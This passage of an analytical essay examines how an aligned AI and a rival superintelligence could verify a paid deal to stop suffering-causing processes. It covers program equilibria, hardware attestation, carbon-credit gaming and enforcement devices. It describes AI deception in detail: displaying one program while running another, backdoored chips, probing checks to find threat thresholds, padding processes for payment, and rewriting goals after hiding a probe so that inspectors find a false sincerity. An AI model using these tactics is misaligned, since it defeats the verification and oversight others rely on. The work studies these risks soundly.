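The aligned AI could also run the rival's program to see what it does. But if the rival's program starts by running the aligned AI's program, which then runs the rival's, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

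When two such programs meet, one may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. At every level, the program has a chance of ε of cooperating without simulating the other, which ends the chain. Each level above then copies this cooperation, so both agents always cooperate. The design resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that copies the other player's last move, except that the earlier moves happen only in simulation.

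Suppose the aligned AI uses this program and the rival submits one that always carries on. With probability ε, the aligned AI pays without simulating the rival. Otherwise, it simulates the rival, sees it carry on, and withholds payment. The rival gains 5 whenever the aligned AI pays, so its average payoff is 5ε, compared with 3 if it cooperated. Cheating is therefore no better than cooperating if 5ε is at most 3, or ε is at most 0.6.

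The rival needs a smaller ε in its own program. An aligned AI that always withheld payment would gain 10 whenever the rival stopped outright, for an average of 10ε, compared with 5 from cooperating. Cheating is therefore no better than cooperating if ε is at most 0.5.

Cheating some of the time doesn't help the rival either. If its program stops with probability p, the aligned AI pays with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The rival gains 5 when it is paid and loses 2 when it stops, so its average payoff is 5[ε + (1 − ε)p] − 2p = 5ε + (3 − 5ε)p. If ε is below 0.6, this increases with p, so the rival does best by always stopping.

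A smaller ε leaves less to gain from cheating but requires more computation. If both agents set ε to 0.5, a chain averages two program runs. If they set it to 0.01, a chain averages 100 runs, but a rival that always cheats gets only 0.05. The aligned AI only has to simulate the program that makes the rival's decision, so it can find out whether the rival will stop the forbidden process without running that process.

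*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that this approach can fail with three parties because the simulations may never end. A program that simulates each of the two others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. If ε is below 0.5, the number of simulations tends to grow and may never stop growing. The paper's solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that every branch ends at the same depth. Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot achieve everything that the exact-copy design can.

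Simulation also works only if the rival's program can't tell a simulation from the real exchange. In a program game it can't, because it receives the same input in both cases. Outside such a game, the program might check whether 5 units had actually arrived. A program that stopped in every simulation but carried on in the real exchange would collect the payment every time.

### Good and bad equilibria

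Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any combination of strategies, including random ones, that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. This result is called a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games.

In the running example, each agent can secure 0 by cheating, so the trade that gives them 5 and 3 qualifies. Much more lopsided arrangements also qualify. If the rival always stops and the aligned AI pays only 40 percent of the time, the aligned AI gets 8 and the rival gets 0. If the aligned AI always pays and the rival stops half the time, the aligned AI gets 0 and the rival gets 4. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing its program alone.

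Reading code therefore makes the trade possible but doesn't ensure it, because the agents still have to settle on one equilibrium. If each agent submits a program that accepts only the arrangement that agent likes best, both may get a payoff of 0, even though they can read every line of each other's code.

Program equilibria can also leave the aligned AI worse off than if the two had never met. Suppose the rival could also expand the process, which the aligned AI would value at −20. The rival submits a program that carries on as before if the aligned AI's program hands over 5 units, and expands the process if it doesn't. The aligned AI's best response is to hand over the 5 units and get nothing in return, because −5 is better than −20. The rival gets 5 instead of the 3 it would get from an honest trade. The threat works even if carrying it out would be very bad for the rival, because the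 rival never has to do so. If the aligned AI could show in advance that its code never gives in to such threats, the rival would have no reason to make them. This works only if the rival reads that code before it commits to its own.

### Seeing only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues study agents that have only some information about each other. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of the other program's code. The belief is a list of the programs the other player might have submitted, with a probability for each. The program cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, called its caution. For example, if that total is 0.7, the program cooperates if its caution is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8.

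The model was tested on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Players chose from eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, programs that always cooperate or always cheat, and several that work by simulation. Transparency was measured from 0 to 1 as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. One set of signals was based on how differently the programs behave, and another on how different their code looks.

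At full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate, and in the second, both always cheat. The third contains a single equilibrium in which they both cooperate about 61 percent of the time. In simulations where the more successful programs became more common, every population ended up fully cooperative.

Cooperation appeared suddenly at partial transparency. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual cheating. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the switch happened at a transparency of 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for signals based on code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at full transparency.

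These figures depend on the eight programs, and a few of the outcomes also depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be. If that question is resolved the other way, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single clean threshold. Even so, the results suggest that the aligned AI and the rival might not have to show each other everything, particularly if they are willing to act without complete certainty.

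### Experiments with language models

In a 2013 tournament, people submitted programs that could read each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. Language models can read both code and ordinary prose, which has made new experiments possible.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84 percent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Today's best models are well ahead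 of the ones tested. But the people who wrote the strategies weren't trying to mislead a reader, whereas a dishonest rival would be.

The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. The copies instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs mostly analysed their opponents' code in the first round and relied more on past behaviour afterwards. When the researchers modelled how populations of these agents would evolve, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their own score took over.

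Glass used nine strategies written in plain English instead of code. They took turns deciding whether to share a sum of money or keep all of it, and a language model worked out what each strategy would do after reading the other. The winner, Mirror, shares with others only if they would share with it, much like FairBot. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is consistent with both sharing and both taking. The language model chose sharing, whereas Löb's theorem proves that two copies of FairBot cooperate. With only nine strategies, the ranking may depend heavily on which ones took part.

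Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave language models even less information, just a score for how similar the other player was to them. They tested nine models, mostly not the strongest available, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, with full cooperation starting between 60 and 80 percent. The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest, because they expected a similar agent to make the same choice.

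But the source of the score hardly mattered. The Gemini and Claude models tested responded even to scores based on random noise. A rival could easily cheat an agent like this by showing it a high score to get it to cooperate.

### The code on display and the code that runs

In Tennenholtz's game, the players hand their programs to a computer that runs exactly what it receives. The two superintelligences have no such computer, so the rival could display a program that stops the process while running one that doesn't.

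Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action the first player wants. They prove that in any equilibrium without randomisation, such a player does whatever is best for itself given the other's action. A rival with this power would therefore keep doing what the aligned AI wanted to pay it to stop doing. An aligned AI that foresaw this would withhold payment, so the trade would collapse even if the rival could read all of the aligned AI's code. If both players can deviate undetectably, the equilibria without randomisation produce exactly the same outcomes as the original game, in which neither player can read the other's code.

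A check on the running code doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the rival secretly swaps its program, and the aligned AI has a probability d of discovering this before carrying out its own side of the trade. The rival gets 0 if it is caught, because the deal is off, and 5 if it isn't. On average it gets 5(1 − d), which is less than the 3 from an honest trade if d is above 40 percent. By the same reasoning, the rival needs more than a 50 percent chance of catching the aligned AI. But a rival would pick the trick that is hardest to detect, so d has to be the chance of catching that trick, which the aligned AI may never have thought of.

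One way to check what code a rival is running is to read its machine's memory while it runs. Inspectors should look at the machine instructions, because even honest-looking source code can be misleading. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that would add a secret back door when it translated the login program. It would also add the same trick to every new version of the compiler. Someone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong.

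Inspectors who read the memory still have to trust the hardware to report its contents accurately. The machine they inspect could be a simulation running on a bigger one, which shows them a clean memory while doing something else. Filling the spare memory with random bits and setting strict deadlines for answers would make this deception harder. But even an accurate reading wouldn't stop the rival from changing the program after the inspectors leave.

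Secure hardware can identify the program a machine is running without the need for inspectors. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with the key. The aligned AI compares this fingerprint with that of the program it was shown. It has to trust that the manufacturer kept no copy of the key, that nobody can forge the signature, and that the rival can't extract the key from a chip it holds. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract such keys from Intel processors. With one such key, a rival could sign fingerprints of programs it wasn't running.

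The agents could also audit how the chips are made. Both would approve the design, watch the factory, and cut open a random sample of chips to examine under a microscope. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, which leaves its visible layout unchanged. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope. Each agent could bring microscopes it built itself, so neither would have to trust the other's instruments.

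Sampling works much better here than it did in the search for hidden sites, because the agents may need only one chip to run the program that decides. Suppose they make 1,000 chips and choose that one at random. If the rival has altered 100 of them, there is about a 10 percent chance that the chosen chip is altered. If the aligned AI first destroys and examines ten others, it has about a 65 percent chance of finding an altered one and calling off the deal. The rival would get about 1.1 units on average, instead of the 3 it would get by leaving the chips unaltered. This assumes that the examination never misses an alteration and that nobody can tamper with the chosen chip afterwards.

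Even if the aligned AI knows exactly what program runs on that chip, it doesn't know whether the rival's other machines carry out the program's decisions. The rival could install an honest program on a perfect chip and ignore its decisions. The agents could avoid some of these problems by building a new machine together and handing control to it, but each would still have to give up control of everything it has, including what it has hidden.

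### Why neural networks are harder to read

The programs in the theorems are a few lines long, and one of those lines sets the condition for cooperating. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number determines when the system will keep a promise. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or even impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network.

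In one common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input. A network with 300 such units can have up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations, and large networks have far more units. A proof that the network always cooperates under certain conditions has to cover every combination that could arise under them. The proof therefore depends on the network having some structure that rules out most combinations at once, and nothing in training favors such structure.

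A network's behaviour can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. A proof that a model cooperates after one prompt would not show that it cooperates after the other. Simulation is easier than proof, because anyone with a copy of the network can run it, but a capable network might distinguish a simulation from the real exchange.

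A superintelligence might not have these problems. It could write the part of itself that decides about the trade as a short, readable program and leave the rest as it is. It would have a reason to do this when trading with DUPOC, which won't cooperate with an agent whose code it can't analyse, even if that agent intends to cooperate. The other side would also need proof that the unreadable part couldn't overrule the short program.

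### Checking code without exposing weaknesses

An agent that shows all its code also shows how to exploit it. For example, an agent might resist small threats but give in to very large ones. A rival that learned the threshold could make a threat just above it. The aligned AI may have especially good reason to worry, since the rival could threaten to create more suffering.

The rival needs to know only whether the aligned AI's code will pay if the rival stops. Homomorphic encryption offers one way to reveal only this. The aligned AI encrypts its code and sends it to the rival. The rival runs a checking program on the encrypted code, and the program produces an encrypted yes or no along with the rival's digital signature. The aligned AI decrypts the result, checks that it contains nothing else, and sends it back. The signature shows the rival that the answer came from its own checking program.

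But the aligned AI can't see which question the rival asked. The rival could have used its checking program to find out whether the aligned AI would give in to a particular threat, and each further check would reveal another bit. Twenty yes-or-no answers can locate a threshold to within about one part in a million of its possible range. To prevent this, the aligned AI could demand a proof that the rival had run the agreed checking program. Or it could commit to its own code cryptographically, run the check itself, and give the rival a zero-knowledge proof of the result.

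The agents could instead each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer. The copies would examine each other's code for as long as they liked, send out only a recommendation to accept or refuse the deal, and then be erased along with everything they had learned. The economist Robin Hanson has described a similar arrangement for emulations of human brains. Using a sealed computer avoids the heavy computation that encryption requires, but both sides have to trust it.

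An agent can also make disclosure conditional. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's design to programs that decide, based on the other player's program, both what to do and whether to reveal private information. The aligned AI could then reveal a sensitive part of its code only to a rival whose program would reveal the corresponding part in return. In all these arrangements, each side must still make sure the code it checks is the code the other side runs.

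## Establishing what the rival would have done without the deal

Proofs, inspections and readable code can show that the rival has stopped a process, but not that it stopped because of the payment. The aligned AI is paying for the difference the deal makes, but it can't observe what would have happened without the deal.

An agent that pays a rival to stop running processes that cause suffering can waste its money in two ways. The rival may have been going to stop anyway, in which case the payment changes nothing. Worse, the prospect of payment may lead the rival to start processes it would never otherwise have run, so the offer adds to the suffering.

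### Processes started in order to be stopped

Suppose the rival runs 100 harmful processes for its own purposes. As before, it loses 2 units by stopping one, the aligned AI values each stop at 10, and the price is 5. The rival learns that the aligned AI pays for stops, so it starts another 50 processes solely to be paid for stopping them. The rival then agrees to stop all 150 and does so. The table gives the results for each period, compared with a world in which nobody pays for stops.

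| | Rival runs only the original 100 | Rival adds 50 for sale |
|---|---|---|
| **Processes stopped** | 100 | 150 |
| **Payment** | 500 | 750 |
| **Real reduction** | 100 | 100 |
| **Aligned AI's gain** | 500 | 250 |
| **Rival's gain** | 300 | 550 |

The aligned AI pays 7.5 units, instead of 5, for each stopped process that the rival would have run without the deal. The extra 250 units are profit for the rival, since it loses nothing by stopping processes it never wanted. If the rival had added 100 processes, the aligned AI would have gained nothing from the deal, and if it had added more, the aligned AI would have lost.

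These figures leave out the time before the deal. If the rival runs the extra 50 for one period to make them look established, the aligned AI values the suffering they cause at −500, and it takes two periods of the deal to make up for that. The two problems can also occur together. If the rival was also about to retire 30 of the original 100 for its own reasons, the aligned AI pays 750 units for a real reduction worth 700.

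### Waste gas made for the credits

The closest human evidence comes from the chemical industry. Factories that make the coolant HCFC-22 unavoidably produce some HFC-23, a greenhouse gas so powerful that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the treaty's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country that destroyed a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, which it could sell to polluters in richer countries. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016), destruction cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. At that peak price, a factory could spend less than €11,700 on destroying a tonne and sell the credits for about €280,000.

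The scheme's designers realised that factories might make extra gas to destroy it. A panel of the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate body, described two caps meant to prevent this. A factory could earn credits only on coolant production up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. It could count waste gas only up to 3 percent of that production, or its lowest annual rate in the baseline years if that was lower.

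But Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, point out that regulators announced the programme in 2003, so factories had until the end of 2004 to raise their own baselines. They cite earlier research which found that some did. They also identify two factories that cut monthly production to less than a quarter of its average after reaching the limit on credits. These factories may have been making some of their coolant just to earn credits from its waste.

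The scheme's board suspended the rules in 2010. CDM Watch (2011) describes a proposal to lower the 3 percent cap to 1 or 1.4 percent, and the board chose 1 percent. Even a particularly advanced factory produced waste at 1.37 percent, so under the new cap no factory could earn more by making its process dirtier. The campaign group EIA (2011) objected in *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* that factories still had an incentive to produce more coolant. The European Union and New Zealand stopped accepting the credits.

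In Russia, waste gas increased at projects that had no caps. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) examined three projects under the treaty's other credit scheme in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* The projects covered two sites, each with one plant making HCFC-22 and another making SF6, an even more powerful greenhouse gas. Two of the projects began with caps like those above, then dropped them in June 2011 and backdated the change to January 2010. Waste gas at both jumped to unprecedented levels in the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. The third project never had caps, and its waste gas rose when the project began.

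Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, not from more production. Two of the researchers estimated that 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79 percent of those issued for the periods without caps, were unjustified. In the numerical example, only a third of the stops are fake.

The timing is strong evidence that the credits caused the increase, because waste rose at all four plants just when making more of it became profitable. The plants did destroy gas, as the buyers had paid them to, and they probably would not have done so without the credits. But they had made much of that gas in order to destroy it.

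The auditors were little help. According to the original documents for two of the projects, the sites had already been destroying some HFC-23 before the scheme, but according to the revised documents they hadn't. One auditing firm confirmed the first version and another confirmed the second.

Munnings and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about 12 factories in China and Mexico, all of which had caps. In their middle scenario, the factories received credits for 5,926 tons of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted even without the scheme, but they also destroyed 5,941 tons without receiving credits, so the errors nearly cancelled out. The result depends most on how fast emissions would have grown without the scheme. With slow growth, the scheme issued credits for about 8,000 tons too many, and with fast growth, for about 34,000 tons too few. Even with years of monitoring data,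 the researchers had to guess this growth rate, and the middle scenario uses a rate that one expert suggested.

Payments for things that would have happened anyway may be a bigger problem across carbon markets. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions. HFC-23 projects were among the better cases, at 68 percent. For wind farms, they found no statistically significant reduction.

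A superintelligent rival would probably be harder to catch than the Russian plants, whose waste jumped as soon as the rules changed. It could add its 50 processes slowly, long before anyone made an offer, so they would look like ordinary growth.

### A baseline from before the trade

The simplest remedy is to base the payment on how many processes the rival ran on a date before it could have foreseen the trade. If it ran 100 then, the aligned AI pays at most 500 units for a complete stop, however many the rival runs by the time of the deal, so the rival receives nothing for the extra 50.

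The baseline can be much too low and still work. The rival loses 200 units by stopping its original 100 processes, so it would agree to stop them all even if it were paid for only 40. The Chinese and Mexican factories destroyed some gas without receiving credits for it for the same reason. Their baselines stayed fixed while their production would have grown, but the credits they did receive were profitable enough that they took part anyway. A baseline that is too high is more dangerous. If the rival's own needs have fallen to 40 processes, a payment of 500 buys a reduction worth only 400.

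It is difficult to find a date that is early enough. Tomasik wrote in 2013 about paying agents to use painless algorithms, and a superintelligence could work out the idea as soon as it learned that some agents object to suffering. The only safe date might be before the rival existed, when it ran no processes. The aligned AI could instead estimate a baseline from similar agents that have no prospect of being paid, much as Munnings and colleagues suggest standardised baselines for factories. But there may be few superintelligences to compare, and they may not be similar.

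The aligned AI also needs a trustworthy record of what the rival was doing on the chosen date. The rival probably kept that record itself and, like the owners of the Russian projects, could revise it once it stood to gain from doing so.

### Removing the deal from the rival's code

An aligned AI that can read the rival's code might not need a historical record. It could run a copy of the rival's decision-making program in a simulated world where nobody offers the rival anything to stop its processes, and count how many processes the copy chooses to run. If the rival added 50 processes only to trade them away, the copy will choose only the original 100.

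The simulated copy has to believe that nobody will ever pay. If it thinks only that this buyer has refused, it might keep the extra 50 going in the hope of finding another. A superintelligent copy may find it hard to believe that no buyer will ever come, because it could infer that agents who object to suffering probably exist somewhere, or suspect that it is in a test.

A rival that foresaw the test could also rewrite itself beforehand. It could give itself a mild desire to run the extra 50 processes, then erase any record of why. The copy would then choose to run all 150 even in a world without buyers, which is what the altered rival really would do without a deal. To find the deception, the aligned AI would have to simulate the rival as it was before the alteration, and the rival may have deleted that version. A missing version would be suspicious but not proof, since honest agents may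 also delete old software.

The rival takes a risk by altering its own goals. Suppose each extra process uses 1 unit of its resources per period. Judged by its original goals, the rival gains 5 units per process if the aligned AI accepts the deal, and loses 1 if the aligned AI refuses and the altered rival carries on. Ignoring what it spends before the deal, the rival gains on average if the chance of acceptance is more than one in six. An aligned AI that usually accepts such deals therefore gives rivals a reason to alter their goals.

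### Paying for the loss instead of the stop

The aligned AI could compensate the rival only for processes that serve some other goal of the rival's. It would trace where each process's output goes and offer nothing if the rival has no use for that output.

A rival that expected this would give its extra processes useful work. For instance, it could use a painful method for some jobs that a painless method could do equally well, choosing the painful one only to influence the buyer. The aligned AI therefore has to estimate how much worse the rival would do with the best painless alternative. That loss is 2 units for each original process and close to zero for each extra one.

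This suggests compensating the rival for its loss, plus a small margin, instead of offering a fixed price per stop. At 10 percent above the loss, stopping an original process would earn the rival 2.2 units, and stopping an extra one would earn it almost nothing. Munnings and colleagues propose something similar for HFC-23, which is to pay directly for the equipment that destroys the gas. It costs about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run. By comparison, one of the Chinese factories expected to earn 8.4 million credits a year, worth €84 million at €10 each. The aligned AI could also compensate the rival in kind, with painless software and the extra computing power it needs. That would be worth little to a rival whose processes had no real work to do.

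But paying the rival only slightly more than its loss makes it harder to trust the rival to stop at all. When the price was 5 units, the rival did better by stopping than by secretly carrying on if the aligned AI had more than a 40 percent chance of catching it before paying. At 2.2 units, an honest rival gains only 0.2 and an undetected cheat gains 2.2, so the chance of catching it has to be above 91 percent. This remedy for padding therefore requires much better verification. The rival also has a strong incentive to exaggerate its loss.

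This approach also fails against a rival that has altered its goals, because stopping the extra processes is a real loss by its new goals. The aligned AI would have to measure the loss by the rival's original goals, so it would again need to know the rival's history.

### Refusing to buy

Ord recognises that moral trade can encourage bad behaviour. For example, a man who doesn't think animals matter morally could start eating meat just to be paid to stop. Ord accepts that this could destroy a significant part of the value of moral trade in some areas, but sees little danger of it making things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed those offers were doing harm.

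This is less reassuring for the aligned AI. Once 150 processes are running and the rival will not back down, paying 750 units to stop them all looks like a good deal, because the aligned AI values the suffering they cause at −1,500. Each purchase can look worthwhile on its own, even if the rival started the extra 50 processes because it expected to be paid to stop them. If there are several buyers, one might also keep paying after the others stop. And if the aligned AI stopped making offers altogether, the original 100 processes would keep running.

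The aligned AI could refuse more selectively, by never paying for disvalue that an agent created in order to sell. The rule would have to cover goals as well as processes, or a rival could get around it by making itself want the extra 50. If the rival could predict that the aligned AI would follow this rule, it would have no reason to add the processes or alter itself, so the aligned AI would never have to refuse.

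The rule leads to a worse outcome if the rival alters itself first because it did not foresee the rule or did not believe in it. The extra 50 processes will then run whether or not anyone pays. In every period, the aligned AI's refusal allows suffering worth −500 that it could have prevented for 250 units. Paying would be better in this one case, but an aligned AI that always reasoned this way would make such alterations profitable.

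The aligned AI will also make mistakes. If it wrongly concludes that a process was created for sale, it turns down a good trade and the suffering continues. If it fails to recognize that a process was created for sale, it rewards the rival for creating it. A rival that has not altered itself can shut down any extra processes the aligned AI rejects, so it risks little by creating them.

A low baseline from an early date looks the most robust of these remedies. It does not require the aligned AI to work out why the rival started each process, and it leaves room for a good deal of error. But if the rival prepared early enough, all four remedies require knowledge of its past.

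### Where trade ends and extortion begins

Jeff Kaufman, in *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), compares the problem to a dispute over an ocean view. Your neighbour is considering a second storey that would block your view, and offers not to build it if you pay. If the neighbour wants the storey, but less than you want the view, you both gain from the deal. If the neighbour only thought of building it to get your money, the offer is extortion. Kaufman suggests that people prohibit such deals, even though some would benefit both sides, because the two kinds of offer are so hard to tell apart.

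One way to distinguish trade from extortion is to ask whether the aligned AI would be better off if everyone knew that it would never pay. It would be worse off with the original 100 processes, which would keep running at a value of −1,000 per period when it could have stopped them for 500 units, so paying to stop them is trade. Paying to stop the extra 50 is giving in to extortion, because the rival would never have started them if it had known that the aligned AI wouldn't pay.

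By this test, the rival could hide extortion inside a trade. If it offers all 150 processes as a package for 750 units, the aligned AI still does better if it is known to accept such packages than if it is known to refuse them, since 750 is less than 1,000. The package as a whole counts as extortion only if the rival adds more than 100 processes. The aligned AI should therefore try to judge each process separately.

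The test depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about how to define that. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong imagines two people who will both die unless they agree to trade water for food. It is unclear whether their deaths are the right point of comparison, because neither of them would let that happen. Armstrong also describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple his pictures of them. This is clearly blackmail if he was following them, but less clearly so if they happened to walk into a picture he was taking of something else.

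Paying agents to stop causing suffering could increase the number of agents that want to cause it, even if none of them created suffering in order to be paid to stop. Agents whose goals happened to involve a lot of suffering would receive the most money, and could use it to make more agents like themselves. A rule against buying from agents who create suffering in order to sell its absence would not exclude them.

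The two AIs might also disagree about who has a right to what, and reading the code would not settle that. If nobody has a right to run minds that suffer, even the original 100 processes are wrong and the rival should stop them for free, so any payment resembles protection money. If the rival has a right to run whatever it likes on its own hardware, it can argue that the extra 50 are ordinary business.

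Where the line falls matters most when someone carries out a threat. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. They argue that using even a small share of resources to carry out such threats could destroy most of the value of the future, because many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and because some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them.

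In the numerical example, the aligned AI gains 5 units from an honest trade. If the rival carries out a threat to expand its process, the aligned AI values the result at −20, which cancels the gains from four trades. If more than one in five of its dealings ended this way, it would be better off never dealing with anyone. Firmly refusing to give in to threats makes them less attractive, but it also makes a rival that has already committed to a threat more likely to carry it out.

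Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to others who do. They say they have not studied the problem in depth. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. A legal system might prevent threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure it would be stable or acceptable to everyone. The system would have to define a threat, and the rival would want a definition that excluded its extra 50 processes.

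## Devices that bind an agent to its promise

The rival could adopt a commitment device that the aligned AI has to check only once, instead of submitting to checks in every period. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other until one swerves, a driver does something similar by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver no longer has to guess whether the first will swerve.

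Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways advanced AIs might make their promises believable and sets three conditions for a good method. It should work for many kinds of promise, not only where circumstances happen to help, as when someone lends an expensive camera to a sibling instead of a stranger. It should not depend on one particular AI design. It should also use up less than the agents stand to gain, which in the paper's numerical example is 8 units per period for the two agents together. Leskelä thinks no approach clearly meets all three conditions.

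| Approach | How it makes a promise believable | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent designs** | Each agent can read how the other makes decisions | The agents may be too complicated to read |
| **Central arbitrator** | A far more powerful system judges whether each agent is sincere | It may use more resources than the trades create |
| **Trust networks** | A and C rely on B, whom both trust | Two agents on their own have no B |
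| **Automated devices** | A simple mechanism reacts to events without consulting its owner | It can't represent complicated terms |
| **Delegation** | An agent with different incentives acts for its owner | The delegate may be as hard to read as its owner |
| **Repetition and punishment** | A breach costs the agent future trades | It is least reliable when the stakes are highest |

The arbitrator might have to be far more capable than the agents it judges. Leskelä points out that the roundworm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons, yet years of work by humans, who have tens of billions each, had left much of its behaviour unexplained. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The agents might be able to spare the resources for an arbitrator if they needed it only for an unstable early period, after which most of the valuable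 commitments would be in place.

### Changing what the rival wants

The rival could rewrite its own goals so that it no longer wants to break the deal. Suppose it gives itself an aversion to running the process that is equivalent to losing 3 units. If the aligned AI has paid, the rival now gets 5 − 2 = 3 by stopping and 5 − 3 = 2 by carrying on, so it stops. But it would also stop without payment, because stopping loses it 2 units and carrying on loses it 3, so an aligned AI that knew this would not pay.

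The rival should therefore give itself an aversion to running the process that applies only after it has been paid. It will then keep running the process if the aligned AI doesn't pay and stop if it does, so the aligned AI can safely pay first. Only the rival has to bind itself, because the aligned AI has nothing left to withhold once it has paid.

The aligned AI gains 5 if the change is real and loses 5 if it isn't, so it should trade only if it is more than 50 percent confident that the change is real. It has to know that the rival is running the rewritten code, not just displaying it, and that no unmodified copy exists elsewhere. It also has to know what the rival did before the change. Leskelä warns that an agent could secretly alter something in its environment and then make itself perfectly transparent. For example, the rival could launch a probe that will run the process around another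 star, erase its memory of the launch, and then rewrite its goals. An inspector reading the rewritten rival's mind would find a sincere intention to keep the deal and no memory of the launch.

Once a rival has its new goals, it has a reason to keep them, because removing the aversion would lead to outcomes it now dislikes. But it still loses 2 units by stopping the forbidden process, so it also has a reason to look for a slightly different one that does the same work without triggering the aversion. The definition of the forbidden process therefore matters as much here as in a written rule.

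Leskelä expects AIs trained with something like today's methods to be messy and opaque. This could perhaps make them worse than humans at making credible promises, since humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them for cooperation. Later AIs might redesign themselves to be easier for others to understand, because an agent that others can trust gets more trades. In that case, AIs would be able to make strong commitments only some time after they had surpassed humans in other ways.

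In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) considers groups of minds that agree to rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal. This would work if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. Dai then asks who could do this once all minds had joined one of two groups. The same question applies to the aligned AI and the rival, since they are the only two parties from the start.

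### A separate enforcer

The rival could install a separate system with the power to stop or punish it, instead of changing its goals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers several such systems for a deal between the United States and China to share future resources. Each country could put AI systems in charge of retaliating against a breach, even if it was too late for retaliation to benefit their own side. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" nuclear system worked on this principle, but an AI could answer a small breach with a small response. Each country could also install AI-controlled systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal.

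One objection, which Forethought also raises, is that the other side has to verify that the enforcer will do what its owner claims. This may still be easier than verifying everything the rival does, because an enforcer can be a single system that both sides examine before it starts work. But the enforcer also has to detect breaches. To outweigh the rival's gain of 2 units from a breach, the penalty must be above 4 units if the enforcer catches half of breaches, and above 20 if it catches one in ten. No penalty is large enough to deter a breach on an undeclared computer that the enforcer can't reach.

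The parties could also give each other the power to disable their assets, so that nobody has to trust an enforcer's motives. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposed agreement on AI, initially between the United States and China. If it broke down, each country could destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since the agreement began, either by using kill switches or by attacking data centres built in third countries. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its in Canada, because an attack there would be less likely to start a world war. The proposal relies on about 99 percent of the relevant computing power being in large data centres that countries could declare.

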